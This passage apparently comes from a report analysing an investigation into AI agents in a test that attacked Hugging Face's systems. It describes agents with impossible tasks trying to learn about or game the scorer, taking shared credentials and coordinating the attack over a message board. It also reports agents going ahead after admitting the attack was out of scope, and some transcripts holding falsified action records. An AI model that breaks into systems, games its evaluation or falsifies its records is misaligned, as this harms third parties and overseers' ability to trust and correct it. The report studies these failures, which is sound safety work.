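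They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, as well as the messages the agents had exchanged, so they could compare what an agent wrote to itself, what it told other agents and what it did.

Unintended faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete in the required way. These agents had started looking for ways to cheat, and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their results. They might have attacked Hugging Face to steal answers or to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had AI agents classify the motives expressed by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have more than one motive.

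| Motive expressed | Attackers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the analysis, about 60% of the attackers were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent could want the records to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

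Some of the agents' behaviour supports the motives they expressed. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection between Hugging Face and their test. Elsewhere on the message board, agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which is difficult to explain if each cared only about its own score. However, some of them had already concluded that they had almost no chance of succeeding, which weakens the evidence of altruism.

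The agents also knew that they were exceeding their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, investigators found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. None concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. A few agents held back for ethical reasons, and one refused to take part, but most went ahead. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." That may well have been its motivating reason, but it is a poor justification, because neither an impossible task nor the actions of its peers gave it a right to break into another company's systems.

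This evidence is better than an apology after the event because the agents wrote their reasoning as they acted. Much of it was also incriminating, so they do not seem to have written it to look good. The investigators looked for signs that agents had manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, all apparently small tests. Agents also rarely wrote about hiding from humans, but the hint experiments show why this doesn't prove they had no such aim.

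The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. It also often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the attackers' motives look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also didn't have time to closely check how the 100 attackers were classified, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the broad finding about the scorer.

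Readers of the report can check only part of the evidence. OpenAI limited raw quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and Wijk and colleagues paraphrased the rest.

The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers, so they couldn't test which motives mattered by changing the situation, as Singh and colleagues did. With access, they could have given the agents only solvable tasks, for example, or told them that nobody would check how they reached their results. If agents with solvable tasks had still joined the attack, then having an impossible task, the reason so many agents gave, would have been a poor explanation.

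The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not pursue this. They could report the reasons the agents gave for joining, but not where those reasons came from. OpenAI could use the report to fix the impossible tasks, but to judge whether the same agents would cheat again when another task proved too hard, it would have to find out what its training had rewarded.
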